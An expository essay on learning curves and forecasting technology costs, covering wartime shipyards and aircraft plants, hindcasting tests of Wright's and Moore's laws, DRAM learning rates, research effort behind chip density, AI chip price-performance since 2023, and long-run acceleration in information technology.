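Management mattered too. In 1945 Allan Searle found that the rate of improvement differed more between shipyards than between types of ship within one yard. If repetition alone drove progress, two yards that had built the same number of ships should have improved by similar amounts.

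Some researchers had also concluded that shipyards lost much of their experience over time, for example when workers left. If so, cumulative production would overstate the experience a yard still had. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used new data from the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. When Lafond and colleagues allowed for experience fading, the time trend explained somewhat more of the fall in cost, but its share stayed close to their main estimates.

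*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) tested more directly whether demand raises productivity in aircraft factories, using shifts in military strategy. When the armed forces needed more aircraft for one strategic role and fewer for another, the plants making them gained or lost orders for reasons unrelated to their own efficiency. Ilzetzki measured output against all inputs combined, so gains from new machines were less likely to be mistaken for learning than they are when only labour hours are counted. He found that demand did raise productivity, with a preliminary estimate of 0.2% for each 1% increase in demand (Ilzetzki, 2021).

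The gains came mainly in plants that were short of capacity. These plants improved their methods, contracted work out and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity met new orders mostly by using more of that capacity. If repetition were the main cause, both kinds of plant should have improved as their output accumulated. Ilzetzki's results suggest that pressure to deliver more than a plant could make was at least as important as repetition, so extra orders may bring little improvement in an industry with idle factories.

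US manufacturing as a whole became less productive during the war, even as the costs of individual products fell. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that the sector's output per unit of combined inputs fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. This decline is compatible with steep learning curves, because a car factory that switches to bombers gives up a product it makes well for one it makes badly at first. It can improve quickly for years without regaining its old efficiency.

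### How much of a learning curve production explains

The wartime evidence suggests that production causes about half of a measured decline in cost, with estimates ranging from roughly 40 to 67% across the three data sets. This figure is a poor guide to any one technology because it averages over many products, some of which showed a strong effect of experience and others almost none.

The share of the fall in cost due to production is also not constant. It equals bg / (h + bg), which rises with the growth rate of production. Production grew extraordinarily fast during the war, with cumulative production of the 523 products increasing by 7.4% a month. If it had increased by 1.5% a month, or about 20% a year, with the same exponent and outside trend, production would have accounted for only about a sixth of the fall in cost. The outside trend may have been unusually high as well, since the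 war also brought new plants and research that benefited many products at once. Lafond and colleagues looked for an effect of total war spending on individual products but found no consistent one.

These shares greatly affect how much acceleration a surge in production can explain. At a measured learning rate of 20%, cost falls by 6% a year when cumulative production grows by 20% a year. If that growth rises to 80% a year, the yearly fall in cost eventually reaches 17% if production caused all of the earlier decline, about 12% if it caused half, and about 8% if it caused a sixth.

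## Sixty-two technologies: how well learning curves forecast

A learning curve can forecast costs well even if production causes only part of the decline, as long as the relationship between cost and production holds. Nagy and colleagues tested such forecasts on their 62 technologies and compared Wright's law with five other formulas.

### The rival formulas

They used every data series they could find that gave both a technology's unit cost (or price) and its production for at least ten consecutive years. The series run for 10 to 39 years and cover chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and a few other products, such as beer. In each formula, the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted cost depends on one or two quantities.

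| Formula | What the unit cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore's law | The year |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production, including the current year |
| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Production in the current year, and cumulative production before it |
| Nordhaus | The year, and cumulative production |

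Goddard's formula attributes falling costs to economies of scale alone. If yearly output doubles and then returns to its old level, the formula predicts that the cost will fall and then rise again. Wright's law predicts that the cost will never rise, because cumulative production cannot shrink.

### Hindcasting

Hindcasting means forecasting years that have already passed, using only data from before them. If a series runs from 1960 to 1980, the researchers fit a formula to the data up to 1970 and use it to predict the cost in each year from 1971 to 1980. Then they repeat this with the data up to 1971, and so on to the end of the series. A single series gives many forecasts this way, some one year ahead and others many years ahead.

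The error is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. In base 10, an error of 0.3 means the prediction was wrong by a factor of about two. Predicting twice the true cost counts the same as predicting half of it, and errors can be compared across products as different as transistors and beer.

Wright's law had an advantage in this test. It predicts cost from cumulative production, so its forecast for 1980 uses the amount factories had actually made by then. A forecaster in 1970 would have had to guess that amount, and a wrong guess would have added to the error.

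Nordhaus's formula fitted the early data well but made large and erratic errors in later years, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. A short series can't separate the effects of time and cumulative production. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar problem with forecasts of whether the best available performance would advance in a given year. Forecasts for 2005 to 2023 used four measures of each capability's own history. Adding twenty measures of the products on the market made the forecasts less accurate in most years.

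The five remaining formulas produced 7,549 errors each, or 37,745 in total. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error grows roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead. It starts between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the formula, and rises by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. With a starting value of 0.17 and a rise of 0.025 a year, a typical prediction is off by about 9% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty. The error in the predicted cost therefore grows faster than suggested by Nagy and colleagues' description of about 2.5% a year.

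Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The errors of Moore's law grew slightly faster as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula was the least accurate at short range. The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was the least accurate at long range, probably because its extra parameter fit noise in the early data.

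Forecast error depended much less on the formula than on the technology. After ten years, the typical error was a factor of 1.47 for the formula whose errors grew most slowly and 1.59 for the one whose errors grew fastest. Across technologies, the same calculation gives a range from 1.14 to 2.1. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast, while solar power was harder. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

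Goddard's formula did only slightly worse than Wright's law, which suggests that economies of scale account for much of what a learning curve predicts. Yearly production rarely fell in these data, so the two formulas seldom made very different predictions.

Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, separated the effects of experience and scale for power plants, measuring experience by the number of units built and scale by the size of each unit. In their illustration, the cost starts at $100 per kilowatt and both effects are equally strong. Building a thousand 1-megawatt units lowers the cost to $6. Building 125-megawatt units instead lowers it to $14 with the first unit and $6 by the eighth. Total capacity is one gigawatt in both cases, so a learning curve based on capacity can't distinguish between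 them.

Pratama and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the fall in cost of several technologies to scale. An ordinary learning curve may therefore underestimate the fall while units are getting bigger and overestimate it as they approach their maximum size. Rapid growth in unit size could accelerate progress for a while, even if total capacity kept growing at the same rate.

### Why Wright's law and Moore's law give similar forecasts

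The near tie between the two laws follows from Sahal's result and the steady growth of production. In a 2017 study of 51 technologies, most of them from the same database, Lafond and colleagues explained why production grows so steadily and how large forecast errors should be.

They treated Wright's law as a random process:

change in log c = −b × (change in log x) + random shock

Each forecast starts from the latest observed cost, and the shocks add up over time. If a shortage raises the price by 10% this year, the forecast continues from the higher price rather than returning to the old trend line.

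A forecast can go wrong because of future shocks or because the estimate of b is wrong. Suppose production grows steadily and the estimate of b comes from m past yearly changes. The variance of the error T years ahead is then

σ² (T + T²/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The T in the brackets comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The T²/m comes from the error in b, which pushes the forecast in the same direction every year and so dominates in the long run. For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the variance is 30σ², and two thirds of it comes from the error in b. The median σ in Lafond and colleagues' table is about 0.07, which makes the standard deviation of the ten-year error a factor of nearly 1.5.

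Lafond and colleagues checked the theory by using six years of past data at a time to forecast later costs that were already known. Once they allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year, the forecast errors were spread about as widely as the theory predicts, so a forecaster can attach a realistic margin of error to a learning-curve forecast. But Wright's law again did only slightly better than Moore's, even though they also gave it the true future production. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too. Neither of these larger tests confirmed Alberth's 2008 finding that learning curves forecast far better than a time trend.

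The two laws are hard to tell apart because cumulative production rarely grows unevenly. Each year's output is usually a small addition to a large total. Suppose yearly output has long grown by 10% a year and is now 100 units, so that cumulative production is 1,100. Cumulative production will rise by 10% next year if output grows by 10% again, by 18% if output doubles, and by 4.5% if output halves.

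Lafond and colleagues derived a general rule for this smoothing. If output grows at an average rate g, with random yearly variation, the variation in the growth of cumulative production is smaller by a factor of about

√tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At 10% growth the factor is about 0.22. In a 39-year series for aluminium, the yearly growth of output had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, but for cumulative production it was only 4.

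At a learning rate of 20%, the doubling of output in the example would lower the cost by 5.2% that year, instead of the usual 3%. Moore's law would predict about 3% either way. The difference of about 2 percentage points is much smaller than the typical yearly shock of about 7%, so a single year of booming sales provides almost no evidence about which law is right.

### What the forecasts show about acceleration

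A lasting change in the growth of production gives a better test, but only if it is large. Suppose the growth of cumulative production rises from 10% to 20% a year in an industry with a 20% learning rate and typical shocks. Under Wright's law, costs would then fall by 5.7% a year instead of 3%. Even if the earlier rate were known exactly, it would take about 25 years for that change to stand out clearly from the shocks (by two standard errors). Only 8 of the 51 series are that long. If growth rose from 20% to 80% a year, one or two years would be enough.

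Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that their database doesn't contain enough cases of changing production growth to decide between the laws. They suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, since some of them had found in 2011 that information technology was accelerating. Their results show that learning curves forecast steady progress reasonably well, but not that costs would fall faster if production sped up.

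Forecasts also become less certain when production accelerates. In Lafond and colleagues' theory, if production has grown steadily but will grow twice as fast in future, the error in b has twice the effect each year, so its contribution to the variance quadruples. For the ten-year forecast above, the total variance rises from 30σ² to 90σ², and the standard deviation rises from a factor of nearly 1.5 to about 1.9.

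Some evidence favours Moore's law over Wright's law. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* found that performance kept improving exponentially even in areas where effort, measured by the number of patents, did not grow exponentially. But this evidence is weak, because patents are a poor substitute for units produced.

Research on how technologies mature is more directly relevant to acceleration. *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, by Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, divides each technology's history into three phases: formative, accelerating growth and steady growth. From the formative to the accelerating phase, the learning rate rose in 35 of 49 series, but the annual rate of cost reduction rose in only 25 of 51. From the accelerating to the steady phase, the annual rate of cost reduction rose in only 6 of 19.

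A likely explanation is that cumulative production takes longer to double once it is large, which can cancel the benefit of a higher learning rate. Some of the apparent rise in learning rates could also come from missing records of early production. If the rise is real, the constant exponent in Wright's law is only an approximation, and forecasts based on a technology's early years will tend to underestimate the improvement from later doublings.

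Slowing growth in production could also distinguish the two laws, since only Wright's law predicts that costs would then fall more slowly. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) found that the growth of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, followed similar S-curves, which start slowly, speed up and then level off. Exponential growth in production is therefore temporary, and many older technologies have already been through the slowdown that a test would need. But the database covers how widely people used each technology, not what it cost. Researchers have studied the costs of wind and solar power closely, but growth in these technologies has not yet slowed enough for this test. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) found that their worldwide deployment had not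 significantly departed from exponential growth.

The S-curves do make Wright's law more practical for forecasting, because the law requires a prediction of future production. Wagenvoort and colleagues' forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead, when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual use. At a learning rate of 20%, a factor-of-two error in cumulative production changes the predicted cost by 20 to 25%.

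### Which technologies are in the databases

Thirty-six of Lafond and colleagues' 51 technologies are industrial chemicals, plastics or synthetic fibres. Many of these series come from a collection that BCG published in 1972. Only four of the 51 are computer or electronic components: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. Hard disks became about 45% cheaper each year and sodium about 1%, so we can learn little about computing from an average over the whole list.

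Lafond and colleagues also kept only technologies that had improved significantly and whose production had grown. They dropped electric ranges because production had not grown, and DNA sequencing because they had no production figures for it. They warned of a "strong sample bias" in the data, and thought such bias almost certainly produced the old rule of a 20% fall per doubling, which was based on a few early examples.

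Technologies that fail are even less likely to appear in the data. Nordhaus told *Nature* that "history is written only about the victors", which is one reason it is so hard to predict which new energy technologies will survive. If a company stops making a product after three years, the record is too short for hindcasting, however little the product's cost fell. The forecast errors in these studies therefore apply to technologies that found a market, and probably understate the error for a product that has just gone on sale.

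A technology can also survive without getting cheaper. Nuclear power did so in France and elsewhere, and it is not among the 51.

Other fields are missing because nobody has measured their progress for long enough. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) counted more than 30 areas of technology with reliable measurements, but those areas accounted for less than 15% of US patents. Researchers had rarely, if ever, made such measurements for software or clinical medicine.

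## Transistors: steady progress and growing effort

Computer chips are the standard example of steady exponential progress, though the forecasting databases contain few chips. Computing was getting cheaper before the transistor, but only the chip industry kept up a regular doubling for decades. Its output, investment and research staff all grew enormously over the same period, so it is hard to tell which drove the progress.

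### What Moore claimed

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components, such as transistors, on one piece of silicon. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explained why the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some size, discarding defective circuits costs more than adding components saves. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about 50. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, reported that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall by 90% in five years, or about 37% a year.

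The forecast depended only on time. Ten years later, Moore (1975) confirmed in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that complexity had doubled about every year since 1959, a 65,000-fold increase, which he attributed to three causes.

| Cause | Increase, 1959–1975 | Equivalent doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5 |
| Better circuits and devices | about 100-fold | 6.7 |

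Better circuits and devices had contributed most, because designers wasted less and less of the chip's surface on wiring and gaps between components. But the newest memory chips were already close to the tightest possible packing, and Moore thought further improvement there could add at most another factor of four. After that, growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines, which on their past trends would double complexity about every 1.7 years. Moore predicted a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. According to the Computer History Museum's account of the 1965 prediction, his newer data also included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

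So the best-known case of steady progress includes a slowdown, from doubling every year to doubling every two years. Moore's breakdown of the growth also shows that several causes can combine to produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and that one of them may be about to run out.

Economists later reinterpreted Moore's law as a learning curve. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2001), in *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*, assumed that computers get better and cheaper as the industry makes more of them, and fitted the same model to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Such a learning curve produces Moore's law if the output of computers grows exponentially, as follows from Sahal's result.

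For transistors, this reading is circular, because the production on the horizontal axis grows partly through the same progress that the curve is supposed to explain. Suppose factories sell the same number of chips every year at the same price, and each year's chips hold 41% more transistors than the last. The price per transistor then halves every two years, and cumulative production of transistors doubles every two years because the chips are denser. The chart shows a learning rate of 50%, whatever made the chips denser. If the number of chips sold also grows by 10% a year, the apparent learning rate is 42%.

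### Memory chips, one generation at a time

Counting chips of a fixed capacity avoids the circularity. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) did this for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, using data on quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of chip, from 4K (about four thousand bits) to 16M (about sixteen million).

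Learning in a chip factory mostly means raising the yield, the share of chips that work. As much as 90% of output may be defective early in a chip's life, and less than 10% later. If the cost of processing a batch stays the same, that change alone cuts the cost of each working chip to about a ninth.

People in the industry commonly said that costs fell by 28% per doubling. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure back through a government report to a 1974 article in *Business Week* and a Commerce Department study of average prices between 1964 and 1975. Prices are a poor substitute for costs because the first firm to sell a new chip can charge a high markup, which shrinks as up to 20 competitors arrive. The shrinking markup would look like learning on a chart of prices.

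Since firms' costs were not available, Irwin and Klenow inferred them from a standard model of competition:

cost = price × (1 − s/e)

Here s is the firm's market share and e is the demand elasticity, set at 1.8 on the basis of earlier studies. Cost would be 44% of the price for a firm with the whole market and 90% for a firm with 18% of the market. In the model, "cost" is a firm's current cost minus the future savings it expects from the experience of making one more chip, so a firm can sell below its current cost at first.

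The estimated learning rates ranged from 10 to 27% and averaged 20%, the same as in many other industries. Adding a time trend lowered the average only slightly, to 18%, but changed some individual estimates a lot. The learning rate fell from 18% to 1% for 1M chips and rose from 19% to 32% for 4M chips. As in Nordhaus's tests, the effects of production and time often can't be separated using data for a single product. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also uses quarterly DRAM data from individual firms, found smaller learning effects after allowing for firms that make several products. The effects were largest early in a chip's life.

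Irwin and Klenow also measured how much firms learned from one another. A firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a chip another firm made. But the other firms together made far more chips, so a firm with a tenth of world output would have gotten nearly three quarters of its effective experience from its competitors. Firms learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. Japanese firms did not learn faster than others, although many people in the United States believed they did. A single worldwide learning curve is therefore a reasonable approximation for DRAM.

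These figures also allow a rough test of whether demand feedback could make progress accelerate. Multiplying the learning exponent of 0.32 by the elasticity of 1.8 gives 0.58, well below the threshold of 1. Published elasticities for semiconductors ran from about 1.5 to 2.3, and even the highest gives 0.74. The product passes the threshold only if the highest elasticities are combined with the old 28% learning rate. At 0.58, falling prices would make production grow about 2.4 times as fast as it would from outside growth alone, but progress would settle at a steady rate. Demand for computing over several decades may be more elastic than this, because people keep finding new uses for it.

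Little of what firms learned from one generation of DRAM chips carried over to the next. Experience clearly helped in only two of seven transitions, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. At the 64K generation, seven firms with no DRAM experience successfully entered the market and five established firms left.

This is a serious problem for the view that Moore's law is a learning curve, because Moore's law describes the succession of generations. If making 16K chips teaches a firm almost nothing about making 64K chips, the number of 16K chips it has made can't explain why it now makes better chips. Young's model in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* fits this pattern. In the model, production gradually uses up each invention's limited potential for learning, so learning continues only if someone keeps inventing. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*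 attributes the learning curve even within a generation to deliberate efforts to raise yields and cut costs, rather than to production volume as such.

### Production, investment or time

New equipment is one way for progress to continue from one generation to the next. *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962) builds a model around this idea. In the model, each new machine is more productive than the last, and machines never improve once installed. The right measure of experience is therefore cumulative investment, in effect the serial number of the newest machine. Progress stops if investment stops, however much the existing machines produce. Arrow disliked forecasts based on time alone, which he called "basically a confession of ignorance", partly because they give a government nothing it can change.

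In *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Geanakoplos writes that Arrow had concluded from theories of learning that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. New machines bring new problems, whereas a long production run brings fewer and fewer. But Arrow also cited a case his model doesn't explain, the Horndal ironworks in Sweden. Productivity there rose by about 2% a year with no new investment, according to *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*.

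According to the LessWrong post on Moore's, Wright's and Arrow's laws, forecasts based on cumulative production and cumulative investment would differ if customers kept buying but firms couldn't finance new equipment. Wright's law would then predict continued progress, while Arrow's model would predict very little. The post's author did not know of anyone who collects figures on total investment in making a specific product, so a proper comparison like that of Nagy and colleagues may not be possible.

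Participants in an online discussion of AI forecasts tried an informal version for semiconductors. One had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, plot Moore's law against the industry's revenue plus investment, and found a poor fit. Cumulative investment fitted notably better, and calendar time slightly better still. Delaying the investment figures by three years made no important difference. The data stopped at 2010, which the participant considered roughly the end of Moore's law in its original form. Cumulative investment would probably have predicted the years after 2010 better than time. But the participant thought this was only because firms invested less once chips stopped improving as quickly, in which case progress was driving investment rather than the reverse.

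These were quick plots, and a slight advantage for calendar time could easily come from the choice of years or data. Another participant noticed that the number of doublings in performance per doubling of cumulative investment seemed to have risen over the decades, though one would expect it to fall as a technology approaches its limits. One suggested reason was that chip design takes a lot of computing, so better chips help engineers design better chips.

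There are at least two more mundane explanations. Missing records of early investment would have this effect, just as missing records of early production do. Progress may also have depended on time rather than investment, while the growth of cumulative investment slowed. Suppose chip density doubles every two years regardless of investment. If cumulative investment grows by 30% a year, density doubles 1.3 times for each doubling of cumulative investment. If that growth slows to 15%, density doubles 2.5 times for each doubling, even though investment has no effect on it.

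Alternatively, investment may matter only because it is how factories get better machines. *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry* models chip-making this way. As in Arrow's model, improvement comes with new equipment, but the equipment gets better with time rather than experience. The two models would produce the same records as long as firms kept investing steadily. The paper also considers the effects of a faster Moore's law from the mid-1990s, so even this famously steady trend may have accelerated for a time.

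### Harder problems and more researchers

Machines don't improve over time unless people work on them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because the growth rate stayed about the same, each researcher's productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was.

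A simple equation describes how rising effort and harder problems can produce a straight line:

growth rate of A = k × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the density of chips, S is research effort, k is a constant, and β (beta) measures how quickly the problems get harder as chips improve. At one doubling every two years, density doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. If effort rose 18-fold over the same period, each doubling needed about 14% more effort than the one before, which gives a β of about 0.19.

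According to this equation, chip density would have doubled only about 10 times by 2014 if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. It would have risen about a thousandfold instead of about three-million-fold, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight. The chip industry's steady progress thus depended on research effort that grew by about 7% a year.

Any steady growth in effort would have led to steady progress, so it is not a coincidence that effort grew fast enough to offset the harder problems. If chips improve so quickly that the problems get harder faster than effort grows, progress slows down, and if they improve more slowly than that, effort gets ahead and progress speeds up. The rate of progress settles at the growth rate of effort divided by β, much as production settles at a steady rate when demand feedback is below its threshold. If effort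 had grown twice as fast, progress would eventually have been steady at twice the rate.

The 18-fold fall in research productivity is also compatible with the rising returns in the informal plots, because Bloom and colleagues measured progress per researcher, while the plots show progress per doubling of investment. On any ordinary learning curve, the gain per unit falls while the gain per doubling stays the same. If research effort grows steadily for long enough, cumulative effort grows at the same rate. An 18-fold rise in effort is 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of cumulative research came with about five doublings of density, which is a very high return.

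The same result limits how much chips can have helped to design chips. Researchers in 2014 had far better computers than those in 1971, and the 18-fold figure already reflects any help those computers gave. The problems still got harder faster than the tools improved. For progress to accelerate with a fixed research staff, each doubling of density would have had to make that staff more than 14% more productive, on top of the help computers already gave.

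The philosopher David Thorstad uses the 18-fold figure to argue against a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI. According to Harris's summary of his paper, Thorstad corrects an earlier argument by Nick Bostrom, who assumed that roughly constant design effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months. On that assumption, more capable designers would make progress accelerate. A commenter on the summary replied that even with strongly diminishing returns, standard growth models still predict acceleration if AI can do most kinds of work and economic output can pay for more AI workers. In the equation above, research effort would then rise with the technology instead of at a fixed rate. The history of chips can't settle this dispute, because people did most of the research and their numbers didn't depend directly on chip density.

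### AI chips since 2023

The boom in AI has created a new market for chips, and buyers care less about density than about how much computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It rose by about 49% a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years.

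The improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2024 gave on average 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. This is a clear acceleration within three years, but a single change of chip generation can account for it. Over a longer period the pace looks steady. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of about 49% a year.

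The estimate depends on the method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, while Epoch's figure of 49% comes from a trend fitted to all twelve. Epoch uses each chip's specified peak performance, which real programs seldom reach. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit. A change in Nvidia's profit margin would therefore look like a change in technical progress.

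Epoch's sales figures show little sign of a learning curve. In 2025 dollars, buyers spent about $39 billion on these chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Cumulative spending since the start of 2023 roughly quadrupled during 2024 and slightly more than doubled during 2025. If purchases had driven progress directly, the larger improvement should have come in 2024, but it came in 2025. Adding sales from before 2023 would narrow the gap between the two years' growth in cumulative spending but is unlikely to reverse it. Learning could still have taken place without showing up in these figures. Engineers start designing a chip years before it goes on sale, so any effect of the boom on new designs would come late. Epoch also uses one price throughout for nearly every chip, so the data would not show a fall in a model's price as factories got better at making it.

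## Information technology since the nineteenth century: a measured acceleration

Three years of AI chip sales are too few to show whether an acceleration will last. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers more than a century of progress in storing, sending and processing information. Doubling times shrank in all six of its measures, by more than chance could explain.

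### Six series of records

The data came from a 2006 study by Koh and Magee, who measured what each technology does rather than how it works. A series can therefore continue when one technology replaces another.

| Function | Measures | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Information per unit of volume, and per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transmission | Bandwidth, and bandwidth per kilometre and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
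| Computing | Instructions per second, and the same per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Like Koh and Magee, Nagy and colleagues kept a data point only if it beat all earlier ones, so each series is a list of world records. This means researchers don't have to track every product, which would be impossible with such patchy data. But someone can also set a speed record by paying for a bigger machine, and the computing series includes both personal computers and supercomputers. The per-dollar measures avoid this problem and are the ones to compare with a learning curve.

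Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance, which assumes a constant growth rate. Nagy and colleagues found that the data curved away from that line. They also found that records close together in time had similar errors, so a record above the trend tended to have neighbours above it too. Treating these records as independent would exaggerate the evidence for a curve, so their model included a correlation between errors that weakens as the time between records grows.

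### A formula for shrinking doubling times

They then fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is the year, and α and β set the level and the pace. The shape depends on λ (unrelated to the λ in Arrow's growth model). As λ approaches 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(α + βt). Progress is slower than exponential if λ is positive and faster if it is negative.

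The growth rate of y is β y^(−λ). If λ is −0.05, the growth rate is proportional to y^0.05, so it rises by about 3.5% each time performance doubles. This increase is hard to notice over one or two doublings but adds up over dozens. The equation has the same form as the one for demand feedback above its threshold, so it also leads to a finite-time singularity, in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β.

In this family, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year, 0.693 times the size of λ. If the doubling time was 5 years in 1900 and λ is −0.05, it falls to 3.3 years in 1950 and 1.5 years in 2000, and reaches zero in 2044. With a λ of −0.04 it reaches zero in 2080, and with −0.06 in 2020.

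Nagy and colleagues estimated a λ below 0 for all six measures, and each difference from 0 was statistically significant. They also calculated singularity dates, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be informative. As the example shows, a small change in λ moves the date by decades.

### How much computing accelerated

In *What Next?*, Gray (1999) describes three growth curves for the computing performance a given sum could buy. Performance doubled every 7 years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. Gray attributes the yearly doubling to improvements of 60% a year in hardware and 40% in software. At 60% a year, hardware performance alone would double in about a year and a half.

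Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, reports a thousandfold improvement between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold improvement between 1940 and 1980. The doubling time was therefore about four years in the first period and about two years in the second.

Such estimates do not independently confirm what Nagy and colleagues found. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that Koh and Magee's computing data came largely from Moravec, and Gray used Moravec's data too. The estimates also differ for the early decades, which matter a great deal because a slower start makes the later acceleration larger.

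Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, searched more thoroughly for early evidence. He compiled data on 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006, and estimated the cost of a standard amount of computation on each, including buying and running the machine. He found 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of a single early machine's performance could differ by a factor of three.

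Nordhaus fitted a separate trend to each decade after 1945. The table converts his continuous rates into yearly percentages.

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
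| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

Measured progress before 1945 is too small to distinguish from none. Nordhaus found that the best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil, compared with Moravec's estimate of 1,000 times. A break in the trend in 1944 fits the data best, though breaks in neighbouring years fit almost as well.

The acceleration was uneven, whereas a formula with a constant λ describes smooth acceleration. Progress sped up sharply in the mid-1940s, slowed for four decades, and sped up sharply again around 1985. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

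### One jump or continuous acceleration

Nagy and colleagues tested a similar idea by fitting two exponentials joined at a break, and estimated the year of the break from the data. They also tried the inventor Ray Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Its doubling time shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so it never reaches zero. If the doubling time fell from 5 years in 1900 to 1.5 years in 2000, it would be about ten months in 2050. By then, the power function in the earlier example would already have passed its singularity.

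Kurzweil also considered the more explosive kind of curve in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He showed that if knowledge grows at a rate proportional to any power of itself above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date. According to Nagy and colleagues, he rejected such equations in favour of the double exponential.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. The simple exponential has four parameters, the power function and the double exponential have five, and the two joined exponentials have six. Despite the larger penalty, the joined exponentials scored better than the power function on five of the six measures, all but bandwidth. The double exponential scored worse than the power function on four of the six.

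The differences were too small to show which accelerating curve was best. Only the simple exponential could be ruled out, in comparisons with both the power function and the joined exponentials.

It is therefore unclear what kind of acceleration needs explaining. If the joined exponentials are right, improvement in each measure sped up once and then continued at a steady new rate, so an explanation would need to identify only a single change, perhaps a new invention. If the power function is right, something kept pushing the growth rate up for a century.

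Nagy and colleagues expected the joined exponentials to forecast poorly, because a curve that allows one unexplained break gives no reason to rule out another. Nordhaus's data by decade already require more than one break. But Nagy and colleagues compared the curves only on the data used to fit them, and they warned that such fits are unreliable guides to the future.

### The acceleration did not continue

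Later data provide a better test. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series for computing per dollar to 2014. According to AI Impacts, computing per dollar in the extended series grew by about 77% a year from 2000, doubling every 1.2 years. This is no faster than Gray's estimate for the years after 1985.

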